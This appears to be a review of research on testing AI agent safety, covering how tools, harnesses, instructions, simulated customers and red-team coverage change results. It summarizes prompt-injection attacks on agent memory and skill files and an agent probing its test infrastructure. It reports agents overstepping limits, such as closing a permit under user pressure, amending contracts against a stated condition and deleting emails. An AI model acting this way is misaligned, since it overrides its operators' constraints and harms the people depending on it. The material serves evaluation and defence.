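A refusal in chat gives some indication of how a model will handle the same request with tools. Llama made unsafe calls half as often on requests it had refused in chat as on those it had not. For Qwen and Command R7B, the difference was small enough to be chance. Overall refusal rates in chat don't help in choosing between models either, since Qwen and Llama had almost the same rate but Qwen's divergence was more than twice as high.

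Some of the divergence may be random, because a model that refuses a request once may not refuse it the next time. Repeating the chat condition would show how much is random. The added pressure had a comparatively modest effect. Divergence rose to 66% in Qwen and 35% in Mistral but did not rise in the other three models.

### One instruction with opposite effects

Gupta and colleagues also varied the standing instructions, and the effect depended on the model. Compared with neutral instructions, encouraging tool use raised Mistral's conditioned divergence from 0.25 to 0.49 but lowered Llama's from 0.37 to 0.25. Because the effects go in opposite directions, this is an interaction between instructions and model whether effects are expected to add or to multiply.

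These figures were published without margins of error. Each kind of instruction covered 128 harmful requests, so if chat refusals were spread evenly, the percentages are based on about 56 requests for Mistral and 97 for Llama. With samples of that size, Llama's 12-point fall could be due to chance. The 36-point difference between the two models' responses is less likely to be, since its margin of error is about 22 points.

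Cartagena and Teixeira found the same kind of reversal with more data. Encouraging tool use increased forbidden calls in five of their models, but in DeepSeek it reduced the share of runs with forbidden calls from 79% to 50%. The immediate reason is that DeepSeek made fewer calls of every kind, averaging 1.8 per run instead of 3.4. Nobody knows why encouragement led it to use its tools less.

Reminders about safety had a more consistent effect. They lowered divergence in all five models that Gupta and colleagues tested. Gemma's fell from 0.25 to 0.03, but Qwen's was still 0.39, down from 0.63. A shop can reasonably expect such a reminder to help, but it has to measure the size of the effect on its own model.

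### Showing the tools without asking for a call

Giving a model tools usually changes several things at once, including its standing instructions, what it can see, and whether the prompt tells it to act. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) separated these changes in tests of eight open models on requests from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents. The table shows refusal rates for four of the models.

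| Condition | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.1-70B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 94.1% | 96.8% | 89.2% | 93.5% |
| Agent instructions, but no tools | 96.3% | 96.9% | 97.4% | 94.0% |
| Tools visible, with a request to answer in prose | 55.1% | 81.1% | 71.5% | 87.1% |
| The same, but standing instructions also ask for tool calls | 39.5% | 73.0% | 64.2% | 85.0% |
| Tools visible, with a request to act | 9.6% | 29.5% | 60.7% | 78.0% |

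Refusal rates fell by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points across the eight models between chat and the final condition. Agent instructions alone made little difference. Making the tools visible accounted for 23% to 62% of the total drop, even though the prompt asked the model to answer in prose. When the standing instructions also asked for tool calls, the share was 35% to 88%.

The scoring method changed at the same step. A language model judged the answers in the first two conditions, while in the others a program checked for calls to the harmful tools. This change probably doesn't explain the drop, because the program would miss harmful advice given in prose without a tool call, which would make refusals look more common in the conditions with tools.

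To investigate the cause, Rodríguez and colleagues looked for a pattern in the models' internal activity that separates harmful requests from benign ones. The pattern they found in chat still worked when the models had tools. It scored a harmful request higher than a benign one 76% to 91% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models therefore still had the information that a request was harmful.

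In chat, models refused most harmful requests even when this signal was weak, but with tools they refused only when it was much stronger. Among the third of harmful requests with the weakest signals, refusal rates were 43 to 98 percentage points lower with tools. The remaining refusals were also easier to overcome. On requests that Qwen3-8B refused both in chat and with tools, an automated attack that alters the prompt succeeded within 40 steps in 92% of cases with tools and 25% in chat.

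A higher threshold describes the change in behaviour, but Rodríguez and colleagues can't tell which stage of training produces the change. They also switched off the models' extended reasoning where they could. The patterns that mark harm in chat only partly overlap with those that mark it when models have tools, so the same signal strength may not mean quite the same thing in both settings.

Gupta and colleagues tested a related explanation, that tools weaken an internal signal that accompanies refusal. The signal was weaker with tools in four of their five models. When they restored it to its level in chat, 90% of unsafe calls disappeared in Gemma, but only 13% to 34% did in the other four models. In most of these cases, the model stopped calling tools rather than making a safer call. The weaker signal is therefore at most part of the cause of the unsafe calls.

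### Tool names, small models and keywords

One objection is that prompts for the tool condition may tell the model what to do. Gupta and colleagues' tool prompts mention specific tools, while their chat prompts don't. A model might call a tool because the prompt named it, and the experiment would then partly measure compliance with a more direct request.

To test whether naming a tool in the prompt increases forbidden calls, Cartagena and Teixeira wrote half of their prompts as goals, with no tool names. Under neutral instructions, only GPT-5.2 made significantly more forbidden calls when the prompt named a tool, an increase of 10 points. Rodríguez and colleagues compared conditions using only requests that did not hint at a specific tool. Naming a tool can therefore increase unsafe calls, but models also make them when the prompt names no tool.

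Another objection is that the Leuven study and *Behavior Beyond Text* used only open models with at most 70 billion parameters. The GAP benchmark included leading commercial models, which partly answers this objection. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models that can interpret pictures, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. A typical request showed a picture of a pickpocket and asked how to do the same. The tools could zoom in, label objects, read text or run code, so any harm came from the final answer, not the tool call.

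All 11 models had a higher rate of failure to refuse when they had tools. The increase averaged 5.7 percentage points and ranged from 2.3 for GPT-5.4 to 12.6 for GLM-5V-Turbo. These effects are much smaller than most of those in the Leuven study, but the tasks and the definition of failure differ too much for a direct comparison.

Takehi and colleagues also tested five commercial models with and without tools under two styles of prompt. Tools raised the failure rate from 22.0% to 25.8% under a short prompt and from 22.1% to 26.3% under a longer, structured one, so prompt style made little difference. The increase also appeared outside the researchers' own harness. Google's Gemini 3 Flash failed to refuse 33.1% of the time in its ordinary form and 48.2% of the time in a version with built-in tools for examining images.

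The failures don't seem to come mainly from what the tools return. When Takehi and colleagues replaced the zoom tool with a fake one that returned the original picture, the failure rate barely changed (34.2%, compared with 34.0% with the real tool). They suggest that a harmful request becomes less prominent as tool results accumulate after it. Consistent with this, repeating the request and picture just before the final answer reduced failures by 7.6% on average. They also found more failures in runs with more tool calls, but this is weaker evidence, because a model that is going to refuse would probably make fewer calls anyway.

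The third objection is that the scoring can mislabel safe calls as unsafe. Gupta and colleagues used 20 fixed rules to decide whether a call was unsafe, some of which match words such as "bypass" or "contraindicated". The rules flagged 1.4% to 3.4% of benign runs with tools. Errors on that scale can't explain Qwen's unsafe calls on 54% of harmful requests, but they matter more for Command R7B, whose rate was 11%.

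The rules also count attempts, so unsafe-call rates include calls that might achieve nothing in real use. In one run, Gemma refused to fetch a patient's record without authorisation, then requested the record of patient 12345, a number it had made up. A real hospital database might have returned an error.

Cartagena and Teixeira detected refusals with text patterns, which agreed with a language-model judge 97.1% of the time. In 135 of the 140 disagreements, the patterns had missed a refusal, so the GAP rates are probably slightly too low. The rules they used to detect forbidden tool calls are less reliable for DeepSeek, flagging 14.2% of its runs on legitimate requests, compared with at most 4.5% for the other models.

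### When refusal training carries over

In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) tested whether training a model to refuse in chat also affects its tool calls, which would mean that refusing in text and withholding a call are related. They trained seven open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, each on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals and 80 benign requests paired with ordinary answers. The training data contained no tool calls. They then tested the models on 296 other harmful requests, each with a web address and a tool that could fetch the page.

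The training clearly carried over to tool calls in three models. The share of harmful requests that led to a call fell by 61.5 percentage points in Mistral-Nemo-12B, 54.8 in Hermes-3 and 19.6 in Llama-3.1-8B. These models still called the tool on 95% to 99% of benign requests, so they had not simply stopped using it.

The results were less clear for the other four models. Llama-3.2-3B made fewer harmful calls, but its benign calls also fell, to 80.7%. Two others stopped calling the tool on benign requests, and Qwen2.5-7B began to repeat fragments of tool calls. Nawal and colleagues call the experiment a pilot because they trained each model once, with one recipe. It shows that text training can affect actions, but a developer can't rely on the effect without measuring calls directly.

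Their other results show why testers need to check both the tool calls and the text. Before this training, 33.6% of the seven models' tool calls on harmful requests came with a written refusal in the same turn. Mistral-7B called the tool on only 7.8% of harmful requests but gave harmful answers to 67.2%, mostly without calling the tool. A test that scored only tool calls would have ranked it the safest of the seven.

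Nawal and colleagues also varied the topic of a request, the action it asked for, and how specific it was. Replacing the harmful action with a neutral phrase raised the rate of tool calls by 19 points on average, compared with 8 points for replacing the topic and 7 for replacing the specific details. The effect of replacing the action ranged from −6 to 40 points across models, and doing so often changed other features of the request. Still, testers who vary only the topic could miss the part of the request that most affects whether a model calls a tool.

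### Covering sequences of tool calls

All these experiments evaluate individual calls or the final answer, but an agent can also cause harm through a series of calls that each look acceptable. The two $1,000 transfers in Yu and colleagues' simulated bank are a simple example, since each was within the limit. Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge that their benchmark misses such cases. They cite work by Li and colleagues in which attacks that combined harmless-looking calls succeeded more than 90% of the time.

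Testers can measure coverage of such sequences by counting the ordered pairs of consecutive calls that their tests include. A refund agent that can look up orders, pay refunds and send emails has nine possible pairs. A test of the usual sequence of look-up, refund and email covers two of them. It doesn't cover one refund followed by another, which the agent could use to get round a limit.

Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *A Matter of TASTE*, argue that benchmarks usually leave such gaps because their authors write a story first and then work out which calls it needs. Their method, TASTE, starts with the calls:

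1. A statistical model proposes sequences of tool calls, choosing each tool according to the few before it. A language model judges whether each sequence could solve a realistic task, and the statistical model learns from these judgements.
2. A program groups about 2,000 proposed sequences by similarity and selects a representative from each group. Swapping one search tool for another counts as a small difference, while swapping a tool that reads data for one that changes it counts as a large one.
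3. A language model writes a customer's story and the database records that each sequence needs. To check that the task is solvable, another agent attempts it with the correct calls as hints, in scrambled order and with some details missing.
4. The program makes the task harder, for example by making the simulated customer vaguer or adding a fully booked flight on the route the customer wants.

Keren and colleagues used TASTE to extend τ²-Bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The share of distinct tool combinations rose by up to 111%. Gemini 3 Flash scored between 82% and 94% on the original tasks, depending on the field and the simulated customer, but only 28% to 61% on the new ones.

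This drop doesn't show how much the missing sequences had inflated the old scores, because the new tasks also have misleading records and less cooperative customers. Either could lower the score on a familiar sequence. Only a comparison using the tasks from before the fourth step could isolate the effect of the new sequences.

TASTE also measures coverage by the sequence of calls that the task's author intended. The benchmark passes any run that leaves the database in the right state, so an agent may pass without making some of the calls counted as covered. Because Keren and colleagues discard sequences that no sensible task would require, the method is better at finding tasks an agent can't complete than at finding harmful things it might do. The discarded sequences could include refunding the same order twice.

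## How harness, instructions and users change test results

Besides its tools, a refund agent's deployment context includes its harness, its instructions and its customers, who may be vague or impatient, or may argue for forty messages. A shop that tested the agent under other conditions can correct the test score with a single number if the change in conditions affects every model equally. Suppose that agents on average fail 3 percentage points more often in long conversations. If every model's failure rate rises by 3 points, the shop can add 3 points to the rate it measured. But the average could also be 3 points because one model's failure rate rises by 10 points and another's falls by 4. In that case, conversation length and model interact, adding 3 points is wrong for both models, and the shop has to test its own agent in long conversations.

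### Three harnesses, one set of questions

For *Safety Under Scaffolding*, David Gringras registered his hypotheses and methods before collecting the data. He asked six leading models of early 2026 the same questions directly and through three simple harnesses:

- ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools such as a calculator, for up to five rounds.
- A critic, in which a second copy of the model looks for unsafe, biased or false statements in an answer, and the first copy may then revise it once.
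- Map-reduce, in which the model splits the question into sub-questions, answers each without seeing the original, and then combines the answers.

The questions covered social bias, common misconceptions, sycophancy, and whether a model refuses harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones. Across 60,112 answers, 75.9% counted as safe with direct questions, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. Gringras had decided in advance to treat average differences within 2 points as negligible. The differences for ReAct and the critic stayed within that limit even after he allowed for the margin of error.

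Much of the drop with map-reduce came from a change in question format. Three of the four benchmarks were multiple-choice, and the models usually left out the answer options when they split up a question. In a logged sample, 75 of 150 original prompts contained options, but none of the first sub-questions did, and only three of the second and five of the third did. The models therefore answered open questions and then matched their answers to options they had not considered.

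To test this explanation, Gringras put the options back into every sub-question. The table shows how many of 200 questions about bias and misconceptions each model answered safely.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
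| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 |

Opus regained 29 of the 32 answers it had lost, GPT-5.2 regained 12 of 30, and Llama regained none. The new prompts also included an instruction to consider the options, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the format. Longer reasoning is an unlikely cause of the original loss. When Gringras asked five models to reason at length without splitting the question, their scores changed by −0.4 to 5.5 points, while map-reduce lowered their scores by 5.5 to 30 points on the same questions.

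The 7-point drop applies to anyone who sends these multiple-choice questions through this harness, but it is poor evidence that map-reduce makes a model less safe with customers, who don't supply answer options. The same mechanism could still affect them. If a refund agent asks a copy of itself to work out a refund and leaves out the limit of 100, the copy can't apply the limit.

### A correction that works and one that doesn't

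Gringras also measured the effect of question format directly, by giving five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open form. The last column of the table shows how much a model's score changed without the answer options, from the lowest change to the highest.

| Questions | Multiple-choice | Open | Change, by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 85.4% | 76.2% | −11.0 to −7.0 |
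| Social bias | 94.3% | 99.2% | +3.3 to +9.2 |
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +2.9 to +32.9 |

A program extracted the multiple-choice answers, while a language model judged the open ones, so the gaps may partly reflect the scoring. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to convert one kind of score into the other. On general knowledge, subtracting 9 points from each multiple-choice score gives a result within about 2 points of the open score for all five models.

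The same approach fails on sycophancy. Adding the average gap of 19.6 points to each multiple-choice score would overstate GPT-5.2's open score by about 17 points and understate Opus's by 13. It would also wrongly rank GPT-5.2 first in open form. GPT-5.2 resisted the user's opinion most often in multiple-choice form (57.1%, compared with 42.1% for Opus), but Opus did so most often in open form (75.0%, compared with 60.0% for GPT-5.2).

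The averages for whole harnesses hide similar differences. Map-reduce raised the overall sycophancy score by only 0.4 points, but on those same questions Opus's score fell by 16.8 points and Llama's rose by 18.8. The critic was one of the two harnesses with a negligible average effect, yet on bias benchmark questions that the accompanying passage answers, it lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9%. On questions that the passage doesn't answer, where the correct response is that nobody can tell, it raised accuracy from 96.8% to 98.6%.

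Instructions to look for bias may explain this. In a follow-up that kept the number of model calls constant, Gringras made the review instructions more aggressive, and accuracy on the bias benchmark fell in all six models, with drops ranging from 2.3 points for Opus to 22.0 for Mistral. If a shop adds a critic to stop its agent from making unfair assumptions, the agent could start saying it can't tell whether a customer qualifies, even when the order record shows that she does.

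Two features of the study limit how far these results generalize. The harnesses are much simpler than commercial ones and have no access to outside information. Gringras also built the experiment's software mainly with Opus, one of the models under test. Excluding Opus reduces the average loss under map-reduce from 7.3 to 5.6 points.

### Commercial harnesses

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) measures how much an ordinary user's choice of harness matters. Its 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from emails and saved web pages that contradict each other, are based on more than 10 million real requests. Twelve models attempted the tasks in five harnesses, with 900 attempts for each pairing of model and harness. The table shows the success rates of two leading models and the average for the 11 models that ran in every harness.

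| | OpenClaw | Pi | Hermes | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.4 | 65.3 | 64.7 | 64.7 | 55.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 60.0 | 61.0 | 65.3 | 60.0 | 63.0 |
| Average of 11 models | 45.2 | 45.2 | 45.1 | 45.0 | 42.9 |

The effect of changing the harness varies by model, and an average can hide this. Moving from Pi to Claude Code lowers scores by 2.3 points on average. Subtracting 2.3 points from each model's Pi score predicts 63.0% for Astra in Claude Code and 58.7% for Fable, but Astra scored 55.4% and Fable 63.0%. Astra was 4.3 points ahead of Fable in Pi and 7.6 points behind it in Claude Code.

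Astra's lead in Pi could be chance, since the margin of error for that difference is about 4.5 points even if we count only the variation between runs. Chance is a less likely explanation for the reversal as a whole, because the gap between the two models changed by 11.9 points, with a margin of error of about 6.4. A different set of 100 tasks could still produce a different pattern.

Models don't consistently work best in their own developer's harness. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did about as well in Pi and Hermes as in OpenAI's Codex. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored slightly lower in Anthropic's Claude Code (45.6%) than its average across the harnesses (47.0%), while Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, from other developers, had their best results in Claude Code. A buyer therefore can't predict how a harness will affect a model's score from who developed the two.

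A harness may also affect how an agent reports its work more than how well it does the work. In the restaurant task, the agent had to name the files that supported its choice. It chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts but passed only 152 times, and in 331 attempts the missing file names were the only fault. GPT-6.1 Sol failed for this reason alone in eight of nine attempts in Codex, compared with one of nine in OpenClaw. An auditor would notice this difference much more than someone planning a dinner would.

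UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, which relays a report by TechCrunch, adds that the harness had a greater effect on the more powerful models. Comparing Astra with the much weaker GPT-6 Luna, this is true in percentage points but not in relative terms. Astra's scores with its best and worst harnesses differ by 9.9 points, and Luna's by 6.2. But Luna's best score (21.3%) is 41% above its worst (15.1%), while Astra's best is only 18% above its worst.

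### Why a harness helps with some tasks only

Help Net Security's *macOS is becoming a proving ground for AI agents* (2026) describes a similar reversal on MacAgentBench, a set of 676 tasks in Mac applications. When the models had only screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard, GPT-5.4 completed 58.4% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 39.2%. In the OpenClaw harness, Claude's score rose to 73.7%, above GPT-5.4's score without the harness.

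OpenClaw comes with written recipes for common chores, such as setting a reminder from the command line. On tasks that matched a recipe, Claude in OpenClaw succeeded 89.4% of the time, compared with 55.9% for a plain screenshot agent. On the other tasks, the advantage disappeared, and most models did worse in OpenClaw than without it. The harness's average benefit therefore depends on the share of test tasks that have a recipe. A shop with an unusual refund process could buy the agent with the best score and get none of that benefit. Reweighting the results can correct for this if testers report the two groups of tasks separately.

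A harness can also affect how much of its own past work a model can use. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports two scores from the same day on the ARC Prize Foundation's benchmark of interactive puzzles. Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% in one that uses OpenAI's features for managing what stays in the model's context. The foundation uses the lower score to compare Astra with other models. The higher score is better evidence of what Astra can do with software designed for it. These two scores can't show whether the 37-point difference would be the same for other models, which would have to be run in both harnesses.

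### Instructions that help in one harness

*CLAWSBENCH* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents behave when an operator gives them more guidance. Its 44 office tasks take place in simulated email, calendar, document, storage and chat services, and 24 of the tasks check for unsafe actions, such as sending confidential figures to an outsider. The study separately varied reference material on how to operate each service and a set of ten general rules, such as rejecting orders hidden in documents.

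When the OpenClaw harness had neither kind, the six models completed at most 8% of the ordinary tasks and acted unsafely in at most 4% of the safety tests. When it had both, they completed 39% to 63% of the tasks but acted unsafely in 7% to 23% of the tests. The agents with neither kind looked safe because they could hardly do anything. A safety test would be misleading for the same reason if the shop ran it before it had finished connecting its agent to the order system.

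The two kinds of guidance interacted, but their interaction in task success is not very interesting, because some interaction is inevitable when either kind alone lets a model complete most of the tasks it can complete at all. For Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, either kind alone raised success from near zero to about 55% to 60%, and adding the other helped little. If the effects had added up, the models would have completed at least 110% of the tasks, which is impossible.

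The interaction matters more for safety. Reference material increased unsafe actions, and adding the rules reversed part of the increase in some setups but not all. In Google's Gemini CLI harness, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite acted unsafely in 48% of safety tests with the reference material alone and in 33% with the rules added. In OpenClaw, the same model's rate was 18% with the material alone and 23% with the rules added. The increase in OpenClaw may be due to chance, because the 95% confidence interval for the 23% rate runs from 11% to 35%. Still, measuring the benefit of the rules in Gemini CLI would have given an operator little reason to expect the same benefit in OpenClaw.

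Li and colleagues trace the higher rates in Gemini CLI to its permissions. OpenClaw blocks all but six shell commands unless someone approves an exception, while Gemini CLI fails open, allowing actions that its safety checks don't stop. Claude Code and Codex, also made by model developers, had unsafe rates within 3 points of OpenClaw's when the agents had both kinds of guidance. The difference therefore comes from Gemini CLI's design, not from developers' own harnesses in general.

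A sensible rule can also cause a failure when combined with a particular document. In one task, a legal review prohibits amending the contracts until the client has been notified. Claude Sonnet 4.6, running in Claude Code, noticed this condition, classified it as one of the hidden orders that its rules required it to reject, and changed all five contracts. Testing the rules and the documents separately would not have revealed this failure. In OpenClaw, the same model never broke the condition.

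### Trust and warnings

An operator can also tell an agent that it has more or less authority. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,072 simulated work scenarios, running each scenario once in a trust context and once in a warning context. A second model played a user who pushed the agent to cut corners. In the trust context, the instructions told the agent "you are trusted to operate independently" within normal operations. In the warning context, they called actions outside normal operations "rare and strictly prohibited" and told the agent to pay attention to the risks of its actions.

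Across both contexts, an AI judge labelled 47.1% of the runs unsafe. The warning lowered this rate for most models, and several models with medium or high rates improved substantially. The Claude models changed little, since Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 already had rates below 10%. The warning helped noticeably when the risk was an agent exceeding its authority or pursuing the wrong goal, but for most models it helped much less when the agent had to resist misleading information.

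So no single correction would convert a score from one context into a score for the other. A low starting rate explains part of the variation, because a model that is unsafe in 8% of runs can't improve by 20 points. It doesn't explain why warnings did little against misleading information, which had the highest unsafe rate of all 16 kinds of risk, at 77.9%. A plausible reason is that a warning helps only if the agent recognises that its action is risky, and an agent that has accepted a false summary has no sign that the warning applies.

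The experiment has no neutral condition, so it can't separate the effect of the warning from the effect of telling the agent that it is trusted. If a shop gave its agent plain instructions, the results could fall between those of the two conditions or outside that range. The judge's labels also add some uncertainty. When pairs of people labelled a sample of 160 runs, they agreed with each other 80% of the time and with the judge 78% of the time.

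### Longer conversations

In one of the scenarios, a test that ended after the user's first message would have rated the agent as careful and missed its later mistake. The agent has to review a building permit whose summary wrongly states that every inspection has passed. After the first message, it checks the original records, which show that the fire inspection is still pending. The user then asks it not to turn the task into a full review. After one more message, the agent declares that all inspections have passed and closes the permit.

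Jia and colleagues normally allowed four turns. To find out what they might be missing, they ran 180 scenarios on five models with limits of four and ten turns. The share of unsafe runs rose from 43.3% to 49.4%. The change was uneven:

| Kind of risk | Up to four turns | Up to ten turns |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that build up over many steps | 62.9% | 80.0% |
| Drift away from the original goal | 62.9% | 62.9% |
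| The other 14 kinds together | 30.9% | 35.5% |

The sample deliberately included extra scenarios for the first two kinds of risk. If all 16 kinds had equal weight, the overall rates would be roughly 35% and 40%, so reweighting changes both rates considerably but leaves the increase at about 5 or 6 points. A tester who knew only that average increase might apply it to every kind of risk, which would underestimate the increase for errors that build up and overestimate it for drift.

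The result also doesn't isolate the effect of length, because every additional turn gave the simulated user another chance to apply pressure. Ten messages from a customer calmly listing the items in an order might have no such effect. Short tests still catch many failures. In 93 of the 170 unsafe runs that Jia and colleagues examined in detail, the agent took its first unsafe step within its first two turns.

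Length can also matter because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so some harnesses compress the older parts of a conversation. Li and colleagues cite a case in which an agent lost its safety instructions during compression and deleted hundreds of emails. An agent whose harness always keeps the operator's instructions in full would not have failed in this way, however long the conversation. The failure depends on both length and harness, so testing the model on long texts outside its harness would not reveal it.

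### Simulated customers

Testers can't hire people for every trial of a customer-service agent, so they usually have a language model play the customer. One of the best-known benchmarks that does this is τ-bench, which has 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks according to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), a paper that criticises simulated users as substitutes for people. As in τ²-Bench, the agent must leave the database in the right state and include the required information in its replies.

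*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), a study from Carnegie Mellon University, compared 451 people with 31 simulated users working with the same agent on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users gave more information at the start, varied less, and objected less often when something went wrong. *When AI plays the customer*, by the software engineer Spurthi Tallam in the Hindustan Times, retells one of the study's exchanges, in which a customer wants to return an air purifier. When asked for a name and postcode, a person typed only those two details, then wasn't sure which order it was. The conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in polite full sentences and finished in three turns.

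Simulated users differed greatly from people. When GPT-4o played the user, 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15.3%. Agents scored higher with most general-purpose simulators than with people, and the simulated users tended to rate the agents more favourably.

Simulated customers are unlikely to raise every agent's score by the same amount when the agents have different weaknesses. A shop therefore may not be able to use them to choose between agents, or to correct the scores by subtracting a fixed amount. Suppose one refund agent asks for a missing order number and another guesses. The two will look equally good with a simulated customer who always supplies the number, but real customers who leave it out will expose the second agent's weakness. The study concludes that success with a simulator shows only that the agent can handle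 that simulator, and that claims about real users need separate checks with people.

Hindustan Times describes a second study, which shows that a simulator's errors can depend on the customer. Liang Chen took 2,790 real chats in which an AI agent tried to sell people a matchmaking service in China, and had simulators write the customer's next reply. The simulators behaved much like customers who eventually paid. For those who didn't, resistance fell from 25.1% in the real conversations to 13.5% in the simulated ones, while replies that weighed up the offer rose from 21.9% to 40.1%. Simulated customers asked about the price when uninterested real customers would end the conversation.

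Chen then told the simulators that they were allowed to lose interest. This reduced the overall bias to a fifth, and the simulators largely stopped understating the resistance of customers who left. But they also became more resistant when playing customers who had gone on to buy. The instruction worked like a constant correction applied to every customer, although only those who left needed it. In a small test at Carnegie Mellon, a prompt based on the team's findings about how people behave made the simulator less realistic, lowering its score from 70.9 to 64.6.

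Tallam proposes three checks before a company relies on simulated customers: whether they do things like leave out details or hang up as often as real customers, whether they react to the agent in the same way, and whether they favour the same version of the agent. A simulator that fails the first two checks but passes the third can still help the company choose between versions, but it can't forecast how often the chosen one will succeed.

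Even the people in the Carnegie Mellon study were acting out assigned tasks, mostly in English and in the United States, with no refund of their own at stake. A shop whose customers switch between Hindi and English in one sentence needs records of its own chats, including those that customers abandoned after a single message.

### Checking the conditions of the test itself

Comparing a test with real use assumes that the testers know the test conditions. Several evaluations in 2026 gave agents more network access than the designers had assumed, so actions meant for a simulation could reach real systems. This is dangerous, and it also changes what the score means, because an agent that can look up a solution online may pass a task that was supposed to measure what it could do alone.

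Details of the test environment can also stop a model from acting. The simulated services in Li and colleagues' benchmark displayed the warning "Authentication is disabled". GPT-5.4 refused 39 runs across 21 tasks in OpenClaw because of this warning, but carried on when it saw the same warning in Codex. Its rate of unsafe actions in OpenClaw, 7%, is therefore low partly because of a message that a real office system wouldn't show. GPT-5.4 also probed the test's own infrastructure far more often in Codex, making 1,471 direct calls to local services compared with 25 in OpenClaw, so a barrier that seemed secure in one harness may barely have been tested there.

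Mistakes in running or scoring a test are easy to miss because the experiment still produces a plausible number. Gringras had to discard 2,000 answers about sycophancy because they came from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro. A configuration error also halved the maximum answer length in the three harnesses, from the planned 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) to 1,024. When he tried out commercial harnesses, he saw a 48-point gap in factual recall that came entirely from a fault in the scoring program. He found the fault by reading the models' answers next to their scores.

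## How much a red team has covered

A red team searches for inputs or situations that make a system fail. It can be a group of people, a program that writes attacks and tries them, or both. Red teams usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts or test scenarios in which they made the system fail. That rate does not measure coverage, meaning how many kinds of failure they looked for and found.

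Suppose two teams each make 100 attempts to get an improper payment out of the refund agent. One team succeeds 80 times, always by posing as the shop's manager. The other succeeds 20 times, in ten different ways. A single identity check might stop all of the first team's successful attacks but at most one of the second team's ten methods.

### Breaking a system often and in many ways

*AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) measured both quantities for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or other text that an agent reads. Its taxonomy has six classes of attack, divided into 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. It counts a technique as covered if it has worked at least once. The table shows results for automated attackers against the open model Qwen3.6-35B, on 949 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel and office tasks.

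| Attacker | Scenarios broken | Techniques covered (of 34) | Sub-techniques covered (of 132) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 21 | 38 |
| AutoPI, reworking one known attack | 68.2% | 20 | 35 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 | 48 |
| AutoPI, sweeping the whole taxonomy | 42.9% | 31 | 78 |

The attacker with the broadest coverage broke about half as many scenarios as the most successful one. More than 99% of Climbing the Hill's successes included the same technique. The success rates are for roughly equal amounts of computation, but the coverage figures for the two rival attackers come from longer runs, which should favour those attackers.

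AutoPI has an advantage in this comparison because the two researchers who built it also wrote the taxonomy, and its sweep tries every entry. To limit this, they had Claude Opus 5.5 label each successful attack three times from its text alone, with the attacker's identity hidden.

The choice between success rate and coverage can also change which attack strategy or defence looks best. Damianakis and Psounis cite ASPIRE, another automated red team, which counts distinct combinations of harm, method and environment. When ASPIRE only refined attacks that already worked, it succeeded 45.5% of the time and found 24 combinations. When it only explored, its success rate was 40.0%, but it found 81. Of three defences in the ASPIRE study, PI-Guard lowered the success rate most, but MELON removed 18.8% of the distinct vulnerabilities, compared with 12.5% for PI-Guard.

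*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target* (2026) found a similar split among older models that tried to break into a deliberately vulnerable computer. Gemini Flash-Lite fully succeeded in 85% of its runs. GPT-4o-mini fully succeeded in 56%, but took 98 different paths in 100 runs. Flash-Lite would therefore be the better choice for confirming a known weakness, and GPT-4o-mini for finding unknown routes.

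### Categories and pairs of categories

The simplest measure of coverage is the share of a taxonomy's categories in which at least one attack succeeded. It is easy to check, but it depends on how finely the taxonomy divides the attacks. In AutoPI's sweep, the same set of successful attacks covered 100% of the classes, 91% of the techniques and 59% of the sub-techniques. Like any coverage figure, it also leaves out anything the taxonomy doesn't list.

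A red team can also test every item on one list but leave most of its combinations with another list untested. In *AutoRedClaw*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) built an automated red team for agents such as OpenClaw, which keep files of instructions, memories and skills from one task to the next. They separately test whether outside text can get harmful instructions into those files (the injection stage) and whether the agent acts on harmful instructions already there (the trigger stage). They list nine risks, such as stolen credentials or destroyed data, and 12 strategies for misleading the agent, which makes 108 pairs.

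Within the first 500 successful attacks, the system had reached all nine risks and all 12 strategies. Of the 108 possible pairs of risk and strategy, it had reached more than 95 in the trigger stage but only just over 65 in the injection stage, which left about 40% without a successful attack. As with t-way coverage, testers see these gaps only when they count combinations, because as few as 12 well-chosen successes could cover every risk and every strategy.

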